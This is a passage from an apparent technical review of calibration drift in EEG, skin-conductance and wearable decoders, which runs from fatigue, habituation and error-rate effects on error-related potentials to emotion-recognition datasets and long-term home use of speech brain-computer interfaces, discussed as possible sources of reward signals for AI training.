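Some EEG interfaces detect which item a person is attending to. In a P300 speller, letters flash in turn, and the flash of the letter the person wants produces a larger P300 response than the other flashes do. If fatigue weakened that response, the speller would need more flashes or choose more wrong letters.

Evidence on whether the P300 shrinks during long tasks is mixed. Taddeini et al. (2025) summarise experiments in which it shrank after long practice at tasks that require people to hold back a response. *The Neuro Patterns Prior to Error Responses in Long-Lasting Working Memory Task* also reports smaller P300 responses at the end of a long task. The review of EEG indices includes one experiment in which time on task changed neither the size nor the timing of the P300, and another in which the P300 became smaller and came slightly later.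 The P300 also kept its size in the Groningen experiment, where the ERN fell steeply, so one measure of fatigue can't predict the gain of every brain response.

An earlier response called the N1, which depends partly on attention, declines more consistently. In *Effect of mental fatigue on hand force production capacities*, 14 people did a demanding visual task with letters. Their N1 shrank between the first and last parts of the task by 0.86 standard deviations at one electrode and 1.62 at another, both large effects. The P1, an even earlier response to the letters, did not change. This suggests a loss of attention rather than a general weakening of the signal. For a decoder that uses the N1, the decline would be a gain change.

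These experiments measured brain responses, not how often an interface made wrong selections. Maswanganyi, Tu and colleagues (2022), in *Statistical Evaluation of Factors Influencing Inter-Session and Inter-Subject Variability*, tested something closer to a working device. Five people watched moving, flickering balls, each with its own frequency, and a decoder used their EEG to work out which ball they were attending to. Detection was worse in recordings with a stronger alpha rhythm, which the team took as a sign of weaker concentration. The team didn't deliberately tire the participants, and five people are too few to establish how much accuracy a typical user would lose in an hour.

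### Habituation

A sudden noise makes most people look up, and their palms sweat slightly. This orienting response shrinks when the same noise recurs without consequence, a process called habituation. Habituation matters particularly for skin conductance, which some researchers would use to detect reactions to an AI system. Abu-Alqumsan and colleagues note that errors a person is aware of also produce larger skin-conductance responses, along with wider pupils and a slower heartbeat.

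The decline is typically steep over the first few repetitions and then flattens. A common approximation makes the response fall with the logarithm of the number of presentations:

Rₙ = R₁ − b log₁₀ n

Here Rₙ is the response to the nth presentation and b is the rate of habituation. Suppose the first response is 1.0 microsiemens, the unit of skin conductance, and b is 0.5. The second response is then 0.85, the fourth 0.70 and the tenth 0.50. The response falls by half in nine repetitions but would take another 90 to reach zero. Actual curves vary with the person and the stimulus, and responses to strong or personally important stimuli habituate more slowly.

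Habituation reduces a signal's gain, but mainly for the kind of event that is repeated. A new sound can produce a strong response immediately after a familiar one has stopped producing one, and the response to the familiar sound recovers after a period without it. Engineers therefore can't correct for habituation with a single scaling factor for the whole session. Suppose a chatbot begins every answer with the same flattering phrase. An annotator may dislike the twentieth instance as much as the first, while their skin conductance barely changes. If the chatbot then tries an unfamiliar and equally irritating phrase, the response returns, and the new phrase appears much worse.

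Researchers try to prevent habituation in their experiments. In *Error-Related EEG Potentials Generated During Simulated Brain–Computer Interaction* (2008), Ferrez and Millán placed each target only two or three steps from the cursor, so that participants saw frequent changes of direction and didn't get used to one kind of movement. This makes the laboratory signal cleaner but less like that of an annotator who reads hundreds of similar answers.

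Habituation and fatigue both tend to weaken responses over a long session. One way to separate them is to insert a new kind of event late in the session. If the person responds strongly to the new event but weakly to the familiar ones, habituation explains more of the decline. If both responses are weak, fatigue is the more likely cause.

### When errors become rare

Most ErrP experiments use a machine that makes errors in a fixed share of its actions. *Framework for Electroencephalography-based Evaluation of User Experience* (2016) describes a calibration task in which a simulated robot went the wrong way 20% of the time. The task's designers avoided an even split between correct and wrong moves because frequent errors might stop surprising people and no longer produce an ErrP.

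Ferrez and Millán tested a 50% error rate with five people. The error-related potential (ErrP) kept the same peaks but was slightly smaller than at a 20% error rate. Chavarriaga and colleagues report a similar reduction at a 40% error rate in Chavarriaga and Millán's experiment, where people monitored an external agent. They conclude that the rarity of errors affects the ErrP but can't fully explain it. At a 50% error rate, errors are as common as correct outcomes, yet people still respond differently to them.

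An experiment at the Polytechnic University of Milan found a larger effect. In *Assessing the impact of stimulation environment and error probability* (2024), 17 students watched a video of a car that missed half its checkpoints, and another 17 watched one that missed 20%. The peaks were higher in the group that saw fewer errors, but their timing did not differ significantly. Decoders scored above 75% on every measure for this group, but for the other group their balanced accuracy, which gives errors and correct moves equal weight, was below 60%.

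The size of that gap is uncertain. The team recruited new people for the 20% condition to avoid habituation, so differences between the groups may have contributed to it. Each person in the 20% condition also saw at most about a dozen errors. EEG markers of attention were higher in that group, and within it, more attention before an error was associated with a larger and faster ErrP. Rare errors may therefore affect the response partly by keeping people alert.

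Between error rates of 20% and 50%, expectation mainly causes a gain change. An agent early in training may make errors much more often than that. When experimenters made wrong presses outnumber correct ones in a button-press task, the brain's responses to the two no longer differed clearly in size. An observer who expects a robot to fail might similarly be surprised when it succeeds. If successes then produced the pattern that errors had produced during calibration, this would be a mapping change, and rescaling the signal could not correct it.

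Changes in expectation can alter the reward even if the person's standards stay the same. Suppose engineers fit a decoder while a robot errs in 20% of its moves, and an error gives a reading of 8. Early in training, the robot errs in half of its moves, so the observer expects errors and each one gives a reading of only 7. Later, the error rate falls to 5%, and each error is more surprising and gives a reading of 10. If the decoded reward is 1 − p, where p is the decoded probability of an error, the higher reading produces a lower reward. The robot then receives a harsher penalty for the same collision because it has become more reliable.

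A stronger response doesn't necessarily make the decoder's flags more trustworthy. As the robot improves, each remaining error may be easier to detect, but a larger share of the flags can be false because there are fewer errors to find. In the earlier example, the robot made 25 errors in 100 moves, and the decoder produced 20 correct flags and 15 false ones. If the robot makes only 5 errors and the decoder detects 90% of them, with the same false-alarm rate of 20%, it produces an average of 4.5 correct flags and 19 false ones, so about four in five flags are wrong.

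The readings of 7 and 10 are invented. The experiments compared fixed error rates between 20% and 50%, so they don't show what happens when a machine gradually becomes reliable or errs only once in a hundred actions. Attention might rise because each error is surprising, or fall because the observer has learned to trust the machine. Researchers could test this by reducing a robot's error rate during a session and asking observers to rate identical mistakes at the beginning and end. If the ratings stayed the same while the ErrP changed, the change would be in the signal rather than in people's standards.

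### From a laboratory session to a working day

A working day is longer than these experiments, and its breaks may also affect the signals. In *The Effects of Time on Task in Response Selection*, participants worked in three blocks of about an hour, with short breaks between them. Their reported fatigue rose during each block and returned almost to its starting level after each break. If the brain's error response recovered in the same way, its strength would fall and rise several times a day, and a correction made before a break could be wrong after it. But people may feel rested before their brain responses have recovered, so fatigue ratings can't show whether the error response follows this pattern.

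The Groningen experiments on the ERN began in the early afternoon, so when participants' responses weakened, it was later in the day as well as later in the task. In the 2006 experiment, participants had also gone without caffeine for 12 hours. Other research has found a larger ERN after moderate doses of caffeine, so an annotator's coffee could temporarily hide the effect of fatigue. Separating these influences would require people to start the same task at different times of day, with and without coffee.

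People at work also answer messages, talk to colleagues and switch between tasks. Yasuhara and Nambu, in *Error-related potentials during multitasking involving sensorimotor control*, note that researchers still understand little about how such context affects the detection of ErrPs. Krauledat (2008), in *Analysis of Nonstationarities in EEG Signals for Improving Brain-Computer Interface Performance*, adds that the user and the computer influence each other. Electrode gel also dries during the workday. Researchers can hold some of these factors constant in a two-hour experiment with one task. By four in the afternoon, an annotator may be tired, used to the chatbot's phrasing and less surprised by its mistakes than in the morning.

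## Reading emotion from the body on different days and in different people

Affective computing is the field that builds machines to recognise and respond to emotion. Many of its decoders use heart rate, breathing and skin conductance, and most estimate a state that lasts for minutes, such as anger or stress, rather than a reaction to one event. Researchers noticed early that the same feeling can produce different signals on different days.

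### Eight emotions over several weeks

In *Toward Machine Emotional Intelligence*, Picard, Vyzas and Healey (2001) recorded one person over several weeks, whereas most emotion experiments in the late 1990s recorded many people for one short session each. The participant was a graduate student with acting experience and was also one of the researchers. She wore sensors for jaw-muscle activity, pulse, skin conductance and breathing while a computer voice announced eight states in turn: no emotion, anger, hate, grief, platonic love, romantic love, joy and reverence. She held each state for three to five minutes using a mental image, such as a blank sheet of paper for no emotion. Equipment faults spoiled some sessions, but 20 complete ones over 32 days gave 160 episodes.

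Measurements of different emotions on the same day tended to be more alike than measurements of the same emotion on different days. *Affective Pattern Classification* (Vyzas and Picard, 1998) described this variation, an early example of calibration drift in emotion research.

The team dealt with it partly by rescaling each day's signals. For skin conductance they used

rescaled reading = (reading − day's minimum) / (day's maximum − day's minimum)

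If skin conductance ran from 2 to 6 on Monday and from 8 to 16 on Tuesday, rescaling each day's range to run from 0 to 1 would turn both a reading of 4 on Monday and one of 12 on Tuesday into 0.5. This removes both an offset shift and a gain change. For breathing, the researchers subtracted the day's average, because the chest strap was tighter on some days than on others. The classifier could also use information about which day a recording came from. *Recognition of Emotional and Cognitive States Using Physiological Data* (Vyzas, 1999) reports that adding this information improved the methods based on Fisher projection, which combines measurements so that the emotions lie far apart compared with the spread within each one.

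According to MIT Media Lab's *Online Emotion Recognition*, the first classifiers recognised 51% of episodes, compared with 12.5% for guessing among eight states. Better classifiers, which selected the most useful measurements and then applied the Fisher projection, recognised 81%. A version of the older method that worked live recognised 43%.

The 81% doesn't show how well the decoder would do on a new day. The tests left out one episode at a time, so the decoder had normally seen the other seven from the same day. The emotions also came in the same order every time, so a slow change over the half-hour session, such as gradually increasing sweat, could have helped the decoder tell them apart. Rescaling is also harder to use outside the laboratory, because the day's minimum and maximum are known only at the end of the day. These extremes are comparable between days only if each day contains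 a similar range of feelings. If an annotator reacted most strongly to an infuriating answer on Monday and to a merely dull one on Tuesday, rescaling would give both reactions the same value.

Picard (2003), in *Affective computing*, warned against concluding from the experiment that computers can recognise emotions with 80% accuracy, because the classifier only had to choose among eight options. Picard compared this to early speech recognition, when a computer had to tell which of eight digits had been spoken. In an early analysis of the same recordings, a simple linear classifier using eleven measurements recognised over 80% of high-arousal episodes and over 80% of low-arousal ones. When separating positive from negative emotions, it recognised 75% of the positive episodes but only 53% of the negative ones, and a reward for an AI system depends on that distinction. The later classifiers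 did better at separating emotions of similar arousal.

One person's recordings can't show how common the problem is. *Emotion Recognition Based on Physiological Changes in Music Listening* (Kim and André, 2008) extended the approach to several people, using music to induce emotions over many weeks. *Affective Modeling from Multichannel Physiology* (Alzoubi, Hussain and colleagues, 2011) focuses on differences between days.

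### Film clips as ground truth

Much of the newer work relies on shared datasets in which people watch film clips while wearing an EEG cap. For the best known, SEED, 15 people at Shanghai Jiao Tong University watched 15 clips in each of three sessions. The researchers chose the clips to be positive, neutral or negative, and the clip's category serves as the label. SEED-IV also has 15 people and three sessions, held on separate days, with 24 clips per session and four labels: happiness, sadness, fear and neutral. *Beyond Modeling Order* (2026) describes a larger dataset, FACED, in which 123 people watched 28 clips covering nine emotions. In DEAP, by contrast, 32 participants watched 40 music videos and rated their own feelings after each one, according to *HADUA* (2026).

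With several sessions per person, researchers can test a decoder both on a new day and on a new person. *Cross-domain EEG-based Emotion Recognition with Contrastive Learning* (2025) does both with the same model. On SEED, accuracy was 88% to 89% in a new session and 84% to 89% in new people, depending on the session. On SEED-IV, it was 74% to 80% in a new session and 71% to 77% in new people. Earlier recordings of the same person therefore helped surprisingly little. More surprisingly, the model in *UF-AMA* (2026) did better on new people than in new sessions of SEED-IV. It recognised 91% to 96% of each emotion in new people, but its average accuracy in new sessions was 70% to 85%.

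The videos are a likely explanation. SEED-IV uses different clips in each session, so a test on a new session is also a test on new clips. In a test on a new person, the decoder has already been trained on other people's brain signals from the same clips, so it could do well by recognising the clip without detecting how the viewer felt.

Xu and Plataniotis (2026), in *How Much of Cross-Subject EEG Emotion Recognition Is Stimulus Memorization?*, tested this with three published methods. A simple classifier could identify the clip from each method's numerical representation of the EEG 6 to 15 times as often as by guessing. They then held out clips as well as people from the training data. On FACED, one method distinguished positive from negative clips with 82% accuracy when the clips were in its training data and 61% when they were new, where guessing gives 50%. After a correction for distortions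 caused by the test procedure, the loss was 26 percentage points. Across all methods and datasets, the loss ranged from 2 to 44 points. These are minimum estimates because part of each method had already been trained on all the clips. On SEED, where two of the methods could be compared, each lost about 12 points. The third reached only 48% in the attempt to reproduce it, against a published 89%.

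An AI system in training keeps producing outputs that nobody has seen before, so accuracy on familiar clips is weak evidence of accuracy on people's reactions to those outputs. Even SEED's results for new sessions are doubtful for this purpose, because its participants watched the same clips each time.

Published accuracies can also be too high because training produces many versions of a decoder, and some groups report whichever scores best on the test data. Suo, Wang and Li (2026), in *Checkpoint Selection and Evaluation in EEG Emotion Recognition*, measured the effect on SEED. When they could choose from 80 versions of a neural network instead of 5, accuracy rose by 6.2 points on the trials used for choosing. On other trials from the same session it fell by 1.2 points, which was within the margin of uncertainty. In tests on a separate session, 2.8 to 4.5 points of the gain carried over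 to other trials, depending on the dataset. But they needed labels from the new session to choose the version, and someone using a decoder on a new day would not normally have those. Suo and colleagues also note that session numbers in SEED-V, a related dataset, refer to sets of clips rather than order in time, so researchers can't use them to trace how accuracy declines from week to week.

For a reward, the direction of mistakes matters as well as their number. In new sessions, the model in *UF-AMA* misread nearly 15% of happy samples as neutral and a similar share as sad. A system that used it would penalise about one in seven outputs that had pleased the viewer. *EEG-based Graph-guided Domain Adaptation for Robust Cross-Session Emotion Recognition* (2025) reports 88% accuracy for neutral states and 77% for happiness in new sessions, with more errors for fear and sadness. More categories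 make the task harder. For seven emotions in new people, *Local-Global Feature Fusion for Subject-Independent EEG Emotion Recognition* (2026) reports about 40% accuracy, compared with 14% for guessing.

### Stress in a single sitting

WESAD, a standard dataset for stress detection, contains recordings from 15 people aged 24 to 35 who wore chest and wrist sensors during neutral, stressful and amusing parts of an experiment. The label for each stretch of recording is the part of the experiment it came from. In *The Personalization Gap in Wearable Stress Detection*, Oliver and Dakshit (2025) trained the same type of neural network on one chest signal at a time, cut into one-second pieces. When the network had trained on other pieces from the same people, its accuracy was above 99.7% for every signal. On a person it had not trained on, accuracy averaged 72%, ranging from 55% for temperature to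 83% for the heart's electrical activity.

The high figures are hard to interpret, so they are weaker evidence for fitting a decoder to each person than they appear to be. Body temperature barely changes in a second, yet it gave 99.9%, and a single axis of a motion sensor gave nearly as much. The network may simply have recognised a stretch of the recording by the person's temperature or posture at the time. WESAD has only one session per person, so, as Oliver and Dakshit acknowledge, it can't be used to separate what is typical of a person from what was typical of that session. It also can't be used to test how a decoder fitted on one day performs on another.

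The results for new people are also less impressive than they appear. Averaged over the three conditions, the network trained on temperature found 34% of the cases, about what guessing would achieve. Its overall accuracy was higher because the conditions were not equally common. *DeepFeature* (2025) tested one method on new people in two wearable datasets, and the area under the curve (AUC) was 80% on WESAD and 55% on SEN. AUC is the probability that a decoder gives a higher score to a random positive case than to a random negative one, so guessing would achieve 50%.

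The SEED and SEED-IV results in the table come from *Cross-domain EEG-based Emotion Recognition with Contrastive Learning*, the FACED results from Xu and Plataniotis, and the WESAD results from Oliver and Dakshit. A dash marks a test that was not run.

| Dataset | People | Source of the label | Same session | New session | New person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEED | 15 | Film clip, 3 categories | – | 88–89% | 84–89% |
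| SEED-IV | 15 | Film clip, 4 categories | – | 74–80% | 71–77% |
| FACED | 123 | Film clip, 9 categories | – | – | 43–64% |
| WESAD | 15 | Part of the experiment, 3 categories | above 99.7% | – | 55–83% |

### Wearables in daily life

Outside the laboratory, emotion is often a minor influence on the body. Climbing stairs raises heart rate and sweating much as anger does, the problem that gave *Angry or Climbing Stairs?* (2018) its title. Standing up also raises heart rate, and a warm office raises skin conductance. In a field experiment by Buse and Pawlik, 104 people recorded their mood and heart rate many times a day during two weeks, fourteen months apart. Mood and heart rate were not correlated, probably because heart rate mostly followed physical movement.

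Healey, Nachman and colleagues collected about 900 hours of skin conductance, heart rate and movement data from 19 people over five days for *Out of the Lab and into the Fray*. Their decoder separated high-energy from low-energy emotions with 85% accuracy, but only for events where raters agreed on what the emotion was and when it happened. The results depended heavily on which stretch of signal the team assigned to each event. Irritation at work has no marked beginning, unlike an error-related potential (ErrP). *Measuring affective state*, by Berkemeier, Kamphuis and colleagues, reports that daily-life studies have generally found only small to moderate effects, and suggests that large differences between people may be one reason.

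*Long-Term Variability in Physiological-Arousal Relationships for Robust Emotion Estimation* (Sakimura, Nagaya and colleagues, 2025), from a Toyota research laboratory, is the longest direct test of drift among these studies. The team recruited 24 office workers to wear a sensor wristband and a smartwatch every working day from November 2023 to February 2024 and again from April to July 2024. Whenever someone had kept still for 50 seconds, the watch vibrated and the person chose a word for how they felt. The decoder used the signals from those 50 seconds to estimate whether arousal was high or low. Waiting for stillness reduced interference from movement but probably missed most strong emotions, and the team still discarded almost half of the data because of noise. Only six people reported both high and low arousal often enough in both periods to be included in the main analysis.

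| Decoder fitted on | Tested on | Accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winter | Winter | 77.1% | 0.586 |
| Winter | Early summer | 71.6% | 0.548 |
| Early summer | Early summer | 73.1% | 0.568 |
| Both periods | Early summer | 73.4% | 0.571 |

Sakimura and colleagues attribute the 5.5-point fall to a change in how the body's signals relate to arousal, and suggest updating such decoders about every five months. But a decoder fitted to the early summer data reached only 73.1% on that period, so refitting recovered 1.5 of the lost points. The other 4 may have come from a harder test period, for example because the workers' feelings or their choice of words had become less predictable. Measured by AUC, refitting recovered closer to half of the loss. The five-month interval reflects the timing of the two recording periods, since the team had no measurements in between to show when accuracy began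 to fall. The decoder was also weak even before it had time to drift, with an AUC of 0.586, not far above guessing.

Heart rate kept much the same relation to reported arousal in most of the six people, while the lowest skin-conductance level in each 50-second window was the least stable measurement. The change of season is a plausible cause of this instability, because people sweat more in warm weather and wear different clothes. In two participants, however, skin conductance barely helped the decoder predict arousal in winter, then became a strong sign of high arousal in early summer. The rescaling that Picard's team used would not correct this mapping change.

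### Heart reactors and skin reactors

People also differ in which part of the body reacts most, which psychophysiologists call individual response stereotypy. Suppose a rude answer from a chatbot raises Ana's pulse by 15 beats a minute and hardly affects her skin conductance, while Ben's palms sweat and his pulse stays level. A decoder fitted to Ana relies on the pulse and misses Ben's annoyance. A decoder fitted to both gives each signal a moderate weight and underestimates both reactions. Rescaling Ben's pulse to his own daily range makes the decoder's estimates worse, because it enlarges small fluctuations unrelated to the chatbot.

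This could explain part of the gap between familiar and new people in the stress results. It would also mean that engineers have to learn which signals to trust for each user, as well as where to set the cut-off. The situation may matter too. Northeastern University's *Fear-Related Psychophysiological Patterns Are Situation and Individual Dependent* compared how well the link between felt fear and bodily reactions carries over to other people and situations, and found that the link depended on both the person and the situation.

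The two office workers' skin conductance became informative between winter and summer, which suggests that a person's pattern can change and that one long calibration may not be enough. This evidence is weak because it comes from only two people wearing one type of wristband.

### Whether emotions have bodily signatures

A decoder for anger can work only if instances of anger have something in common, and psychologists have disagreed for decades about whether they do. *Context-aware experience sampling reveals the scale of variation in affective experience* describes the main positions. On the classical view, each emotion has its own pattern of activity in the autonomic nervous system, which controls the heart, sweat glands and other organs. Variation around that pattern comes from factors outside the emotion, such as people suppressing their feelings, following social rules about showing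 them, or not feeling very strongly in a laboratory. In a weaker version of this view, instances of anger can differ from one another, but there is still a typical pattern that identifies them, much as a fingerprint identifies a person even when pressure or sweat alters the print.

Siegel, Sands and colleagues (2018), in *Emotion Fingerprints or Emotion Populations?*, used a meta-analysis of autonomic responses to test whether different emotions produce distinct patterns. *Psychophysiological Effects of Downregulating Negative Emotions* reports that they could not confirm this. Lisa Feldman Barrett, one of the researchers, draws on this and three other meta-analyses in *Variation is the norm* to argue that the same emotion involves different bodily responses in different people, and in the same person on different occasions. She does not think the responses are random, since they may suit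 the situation. For example, someone angry in a meeting has to prepare for different things than someone angry in a fight.

Other researchers do find patterns. A 2011 meta-analysis by Lench, Flores and Bench reported that distinct emotions predict changes in physiology, behaviour and judgement. Siegel, Barrett and two colleagues published a critical comment on it in 2013. *Peripheral physiological changes during emotion*, a reading list for Barrett's book *How Emotions Are Made*, includes both papers. *A Bayesian Model of Category-Specific Emotional Brain Responses* draws on many studies and locates the signature of an emotion in activity spread over several brain networks rather than in one "fear centre". In *Dynamic autonomic nervous system states arise during emotions*, healthy older adults watched clips chosen to cause five emotions, and certain bodily states occurred more often during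 some clips than others. But everyone saw the clips in the same order, so tiredness or the order itself may have contributed.

*Comparing supervised and unsupervised approaches to emotion categorization* criticises the way such patterns are usually found. Researchers choose clips or stories that separate the emotions as clearly as possible, then train a classifier to reproduce the categories they started with. Success shows that the classifier can tell those situations apart, but not that it has found what all instances of fear have in common. The EEG decoders that recognised film clips rather than emotions are an example.

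Meta-analyses can hide consistent individual responses by averaging across people. If Ana reacts with her heart and Ben with his skin, their average may show no clear pattern, even if each reacts the same way every time. A decoder fitted to one person needs only that person's responses to be consistent. The MIT experiment offers some evidence of such consistency, because one woman's emotions were recognisable over several weeks once the day was taken into account. But she deliberately produced each emotion using the same images, which probably made her responses more uniform than they would be for anger or joy in ordinary life.

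The dispute affects what engineers can expect from recalibration. If each person has a stable pattern for anger that heat, tiredness or sensor position obscures, a short refit each morning could recover it. If the response varies with the situation, a decoder fitted to anger at a slow website may miss anger at an insulting answer ten minutes later, and refitting it more often to the same website won't help. Engineers would have to collect labels in a wider range of situations or give the decoder information about the situation.

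A reward signal may not require identifying specific emotions. Picard reports that work at MIT moved on to broader distinctions, such as between a person's state when all is going well with the computer and their state when they encounter annoying usability problems. Such a state can mix several emotions, as long as the mixture is recognisable. This is closer to what an AI system would have to learn from a user, but it still requires signals that separate good from bad. The review of emotion regulation associates heart rate, facial muscles and the startle reflex with pleasantness, which may make them more useful here than skin conductance.

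### When the label changes

Every accuracy figure in this section compares a decoder's output with a label, and the label can drift too. Picard notes that people often find it hard to name what they feel with a single word, although nobody else has better access to it. Someone who called a busy afternoon "nervous" in November may call a similar one "happy" in May because they have grown used to the job or now use the word differently. *Wearable Affective Life-Log System for Understanding Emotion Dynamics in Daily Life* (2019) gives the example of a cup of coffee that relaxes a person in a quiet kitchen but not the next day in a crowded café. The new label is correct in that case because the feeling has changed. Researchers can't tell from the reports alone whether the feeling or the person's use of the word has changed.

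A little arithmetic shows why this makes drift hard to measure. Suppose there are two possible states, the decoder identifies the person's real state with probability a, the person's report is right with probability q, and their errors are independent. The decoder and the report agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

measured accuracy = a × q + (1 − a) × (1 − q)

With a = 0.90 and q = 0.95, measured accuracy is 86%. It drops to 78% if the reports become less reliable and q falls to 0.85, even though the decoder is as good as before. It would drop by the same amount if the reports stayed the same but the decoder got worse and a fell to about 0.81. Refitting might repair a worse decoder, but if the reports have become less reliable, it would fit a sound decoder to worse labels. The office workers' lower accuracy in early summer, which persisted even with a freshly fitted decoder,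 could come from less reliable reports, a worse decoder, or both.

Labels taken from film clips don't depend on how participants use emotion words, which can change, but they are accurate only if every viewer feels what the researchers intended. SEED's participants watched the same clips in three sessions. A funny clip is usually less funny the third time but keeps its positive label, so a decoder that correctly detected a viewer's boredom would be marked wrong.

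To separate the two kinds of change, researchers could adapt the test that used identical robot mistakes, and have people wear the sensors while rating the same AI outputs weeks apart. If the ratings and the decoder's estimates changed together, the person's opinion might really have changed. Repetition interferes with this test because people may remember and repeat their earlier rating, while their skin conductance habituates to an answer they have already seen.

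## Brain interfaces used at home for months and years

People who speak or type through a brain-computer interface know what they meant and can see on a screen whether the decoder got it right, whereas office workers who label their own feelings can't always be sure of the right word. Some paralysed people have used these interfaces at home for months or years, and their experience is the strongest evidence that engineers can keep calibration drift under control.

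### A speech decoder in daily use

*Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* (Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues, 2026) describes a man with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that gradually destroys the nerve cells controlling the muscles. When he joined the trial in 2023, he was 45 and paralysed, and his speech was very hard to understand. Surgeons placed four small arrays of 64 electrodes each in the part of his cortex that controls speech. When he tries to speak, a neural network estimates every 80 milliseconds which speech sound he is attempting, and a language model turns these estimates into the most likely words from a vocabulary of 125,000. A second decoder moves a computer cursor when he imagines moving his hand.

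A research assistant had to be present for the first nine months. After that, the participant's carers connected the equipment in about 20 minutes, and he could then use it for up to 19 hours without further help. He used it on 444 of 653 days, including 364 of the last 397, for more than 3,800 hours in total. He held a full-time job, wrote emails and talked with his family. The system decoded 183,060 sentences at an average of 56 words a minute, compared with about six words a minute when he had used a head-controlled mouse.

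After each sentence he rated the text, usually by looking at a button on the screen. He rated 53.3% of sentences as correct straight away, corrected another 12.9% himself and rated 26.1% as mostly correct. Card and colleagues combine these three groups when they describe 92% of sentences as at least mostly correct, so the figure includes sentences he had corrected. "Mostly correct" meant that roughly two-thirds of the words were right, which can leave a sentence hard to follow, as in "very decision because you will see so many jokes".

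When the participant read prompted sentences from a screen, word accuracy exceeded 99%. Conversation was harder, partly because he often ran several sentences together, and a longer utterance has more chances to contain a mistake. Fatigue, speaking speed and topic also affected accuracy.

For calibration drift, the trend over time matters more than the average. The share of fully correct sentences rose in the later months, even though the participant's sentences became longer. But the team kept fixing bugs and upgrading the decoder, so the results don't show how long one decoder would have lasted without these changes.

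### How the decoder kept up

The quickest correction rescales the signal from each electrode:

rescaled reading = (reading − recent average) / recent standard deviation

The average and standard deviation come from the previous 5 to 20 utterances. If an electrode's baseline rises during the morning, its recent average rises too, so subtracting it removes the shift. Dividing by the standard deviation likewise removes changes in gain. Picard's team rescaled emotional signals in a similar way, but needed the whole day's minimum and maximum. The method also suits speech better than emotion, because twenty sentences contain most of the sounds of English and batches are similar to one another.

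Slower changes call for a layer of the network that is specific to each day. In the version the man used from day 600, this layer adds a list of numbers to the incoming signal:

input to the shared layers = x + b

Here x is the rescaled signal and b is the day's list, which the network learns from that day's sentences. All days share the later layers, so the decoder can still use what it learned months earlier about the brain activity behind each sound. With this network, adding b worked better than the more complicated daily transformation used in the previous version. This would be expected if much of the change between days was an offset shift, but the new network's design may also explain it.

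The system continued training (fine-tuning) in the background during use. It created a new daily list after five or six sentences. Each later sentence had a 67% chance of joining the training data, and the system kept the rest for testing. It mixed the day's sentences with some from three earlier days, which helps prevent the decoder from adapting too closely to one morning. It saved a new version only if accuracy improved on the test sentences.

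The team first pretrained the network on labelled recordings from all previous days. Pretraining the later version took 24 to 36 hours on a single graphics card. The team added noise and constant offsets to the recordings, so the network also trained on artificial drift.

The labels came from two sources. The first was a set of up to 20 prompted sentences, with text known in advance, that the man could read or skip at the start of a day. The second was sentences from ordinary conversation that he had confirmed as correct. He knew that his ratings would help recalibrate the decoder, so he had a reason to be accurate. He reported pressing the wrong button for fewer than 1% of sentences, but Card and colleagues had no independent way to check this.

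This is supervised recalibration with very little extra work. It favours sentences that the decoder already handles well, because a sentence marked "incorrect" and left uncorrected provides no right answer to learn from. Prompted sentences partly compensate, since their text is a valid label even when the decoder gets them wrong. The method is harder to transfer to AI training, because an annotator who confirmed every decoded reaction would already have given the rating that the decoder was supposed to replace.

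The man regularly calibrated the cursor decoder, which had no background updates, by steering the cursor to targets on the screen. The system assumed that he wanted to move straight towards each target and stop when he touched it. At first this calibration took an average of 16.9 minutes a day. On day 654 the team introduced a neural network trained on up to 44 earlier calibration sessions, and the average fell to 9.2 minutes. The time he needed to gain control of the cursor fell from 2.0 minutes to 0.8. These improvements are less certain than the speech results because the study ended on day 678, less than four weeks after the change.

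The new network, trained on dozens of sessions, did not change during the daily calibration. The man still calibrated every day to refit the decoder for mouse clicks and to update the average and standard deviation of each electrode's signal.

### What stayed the same in the brain

Good results could come from stable brain signals or from constant correction of unstable ones. To find out how stable the signals were, Card and colleagues measured how much activity at each electrode changed between rest and speech. For each array this gave a list of 64 numbers per day, and they compared the lists using cosine similarity:

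similarity = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

Here, a and b are the lists from two days, and the result is 1 if the pattern across the electrodes is the same and 0 if the patterns are unrelated. In three of the four arrays, the average similarity stayed above 0.6 even for days more than 18 months apart. The exception was an array that responded little to speech and more to imagined hand movements, so it had little speech pattern to preserve. More than 90% of the electrodes on each array could detect nerve impulses throughout the study.

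This is good evidence that the signal lasted, but weaker evidence that a fixed decoder would have kept working. If every electrode's response fell by half, the cosine similarity would still be 1, so it would not detect a uniform gain change across the array. It also compares speech with rest, whereas the decoder has to distinguish one speech sound from another. The differences between speech sounds could drift while the broad pattern stayed the same.

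The man also changed how he used the device. At first he tried to speak aloud, but over time he switched to moving his face without using his voice, which he found less tiring. His speed rose from about 30 to more than 50 words a minute. In prompted tests, silent speech was much faster than voiced speech but less accurate (96.5%, compared with more than 99%). The two ways of speaking produce different brain activity, so the switch was a mapping change, which fine-tuning on confirmed sentences can correct. Similarly, he first moved the cursor by imagining his hand on a mouse and later by what he called "intuition".

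### Twenty-five months with electrodes on the surface

A fixed decoder did last for more than a year in Ouyang, Walmsley and colleagues (2026), *Stable speech BCI performance during slow progression of ALS*. The participant, another man with ALS, had electrodes on the surface of his brain instead of inside the cortex. He could still speak, though strangers found him hard to understand. He repeated 12 syllables, such as "bah" and "zoo", in up to three sessions a week over 25 months. The team used fast brain activity (70 to 170 cycles a second) to work out which syllable he had said.

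Researchers fitted one decoder to recordings from the first six months and another to recordings from months 7 to 11, using 40 days of training data for each. Neither decoder changed afterwards.

| Decoder fitted on | Tested on | Average accuracy | Change over time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Months 1–6 | Months 7–25 | 55.7% | Fell by about 0.02 points a day |
| Months 7–11 | Months 12–25 | 65.9% | No significant decline |

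Guessing would give 8.3% accuracy. The first decoder's accuracy fell by about 11 points over the 554 days of testing. The later decoder had an advantage because its training data was recorded closer to its tests, but its steady accuracy suggests that the signal itself had settled. During the first six months, the response to speech had grown from about 1.2 to 2.6 decibels above the resting level. It then stayed at around 2 decibels, so speech raised the signal's power by almost 60%.

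The absolute strength of the signal fell during those later months, both at rest and during speech. This did little harm because the team compared each response with the signal in the half-second before the man heard the syllable. If the signal weakens by the same proportion in both periods, the comparison gives the same result. An error decoder could similarly compare each response with the signal just before a robot moves, although this would not restore a response weakened by the observer's tiredness.

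Ouyang and colleagues tested their decoders on stored recordings, so the man didn't communicate through them. Other people with surface electrodes have used simpler devices at home for years. One person with ALS who could no longer move or speak chose icons on a screen with a brain signal that worked like a mouse click. A click decoder has to distinguish only two states, so it can tolerate more drift than one that distinguishes 12 syllables.

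### Why implants drift

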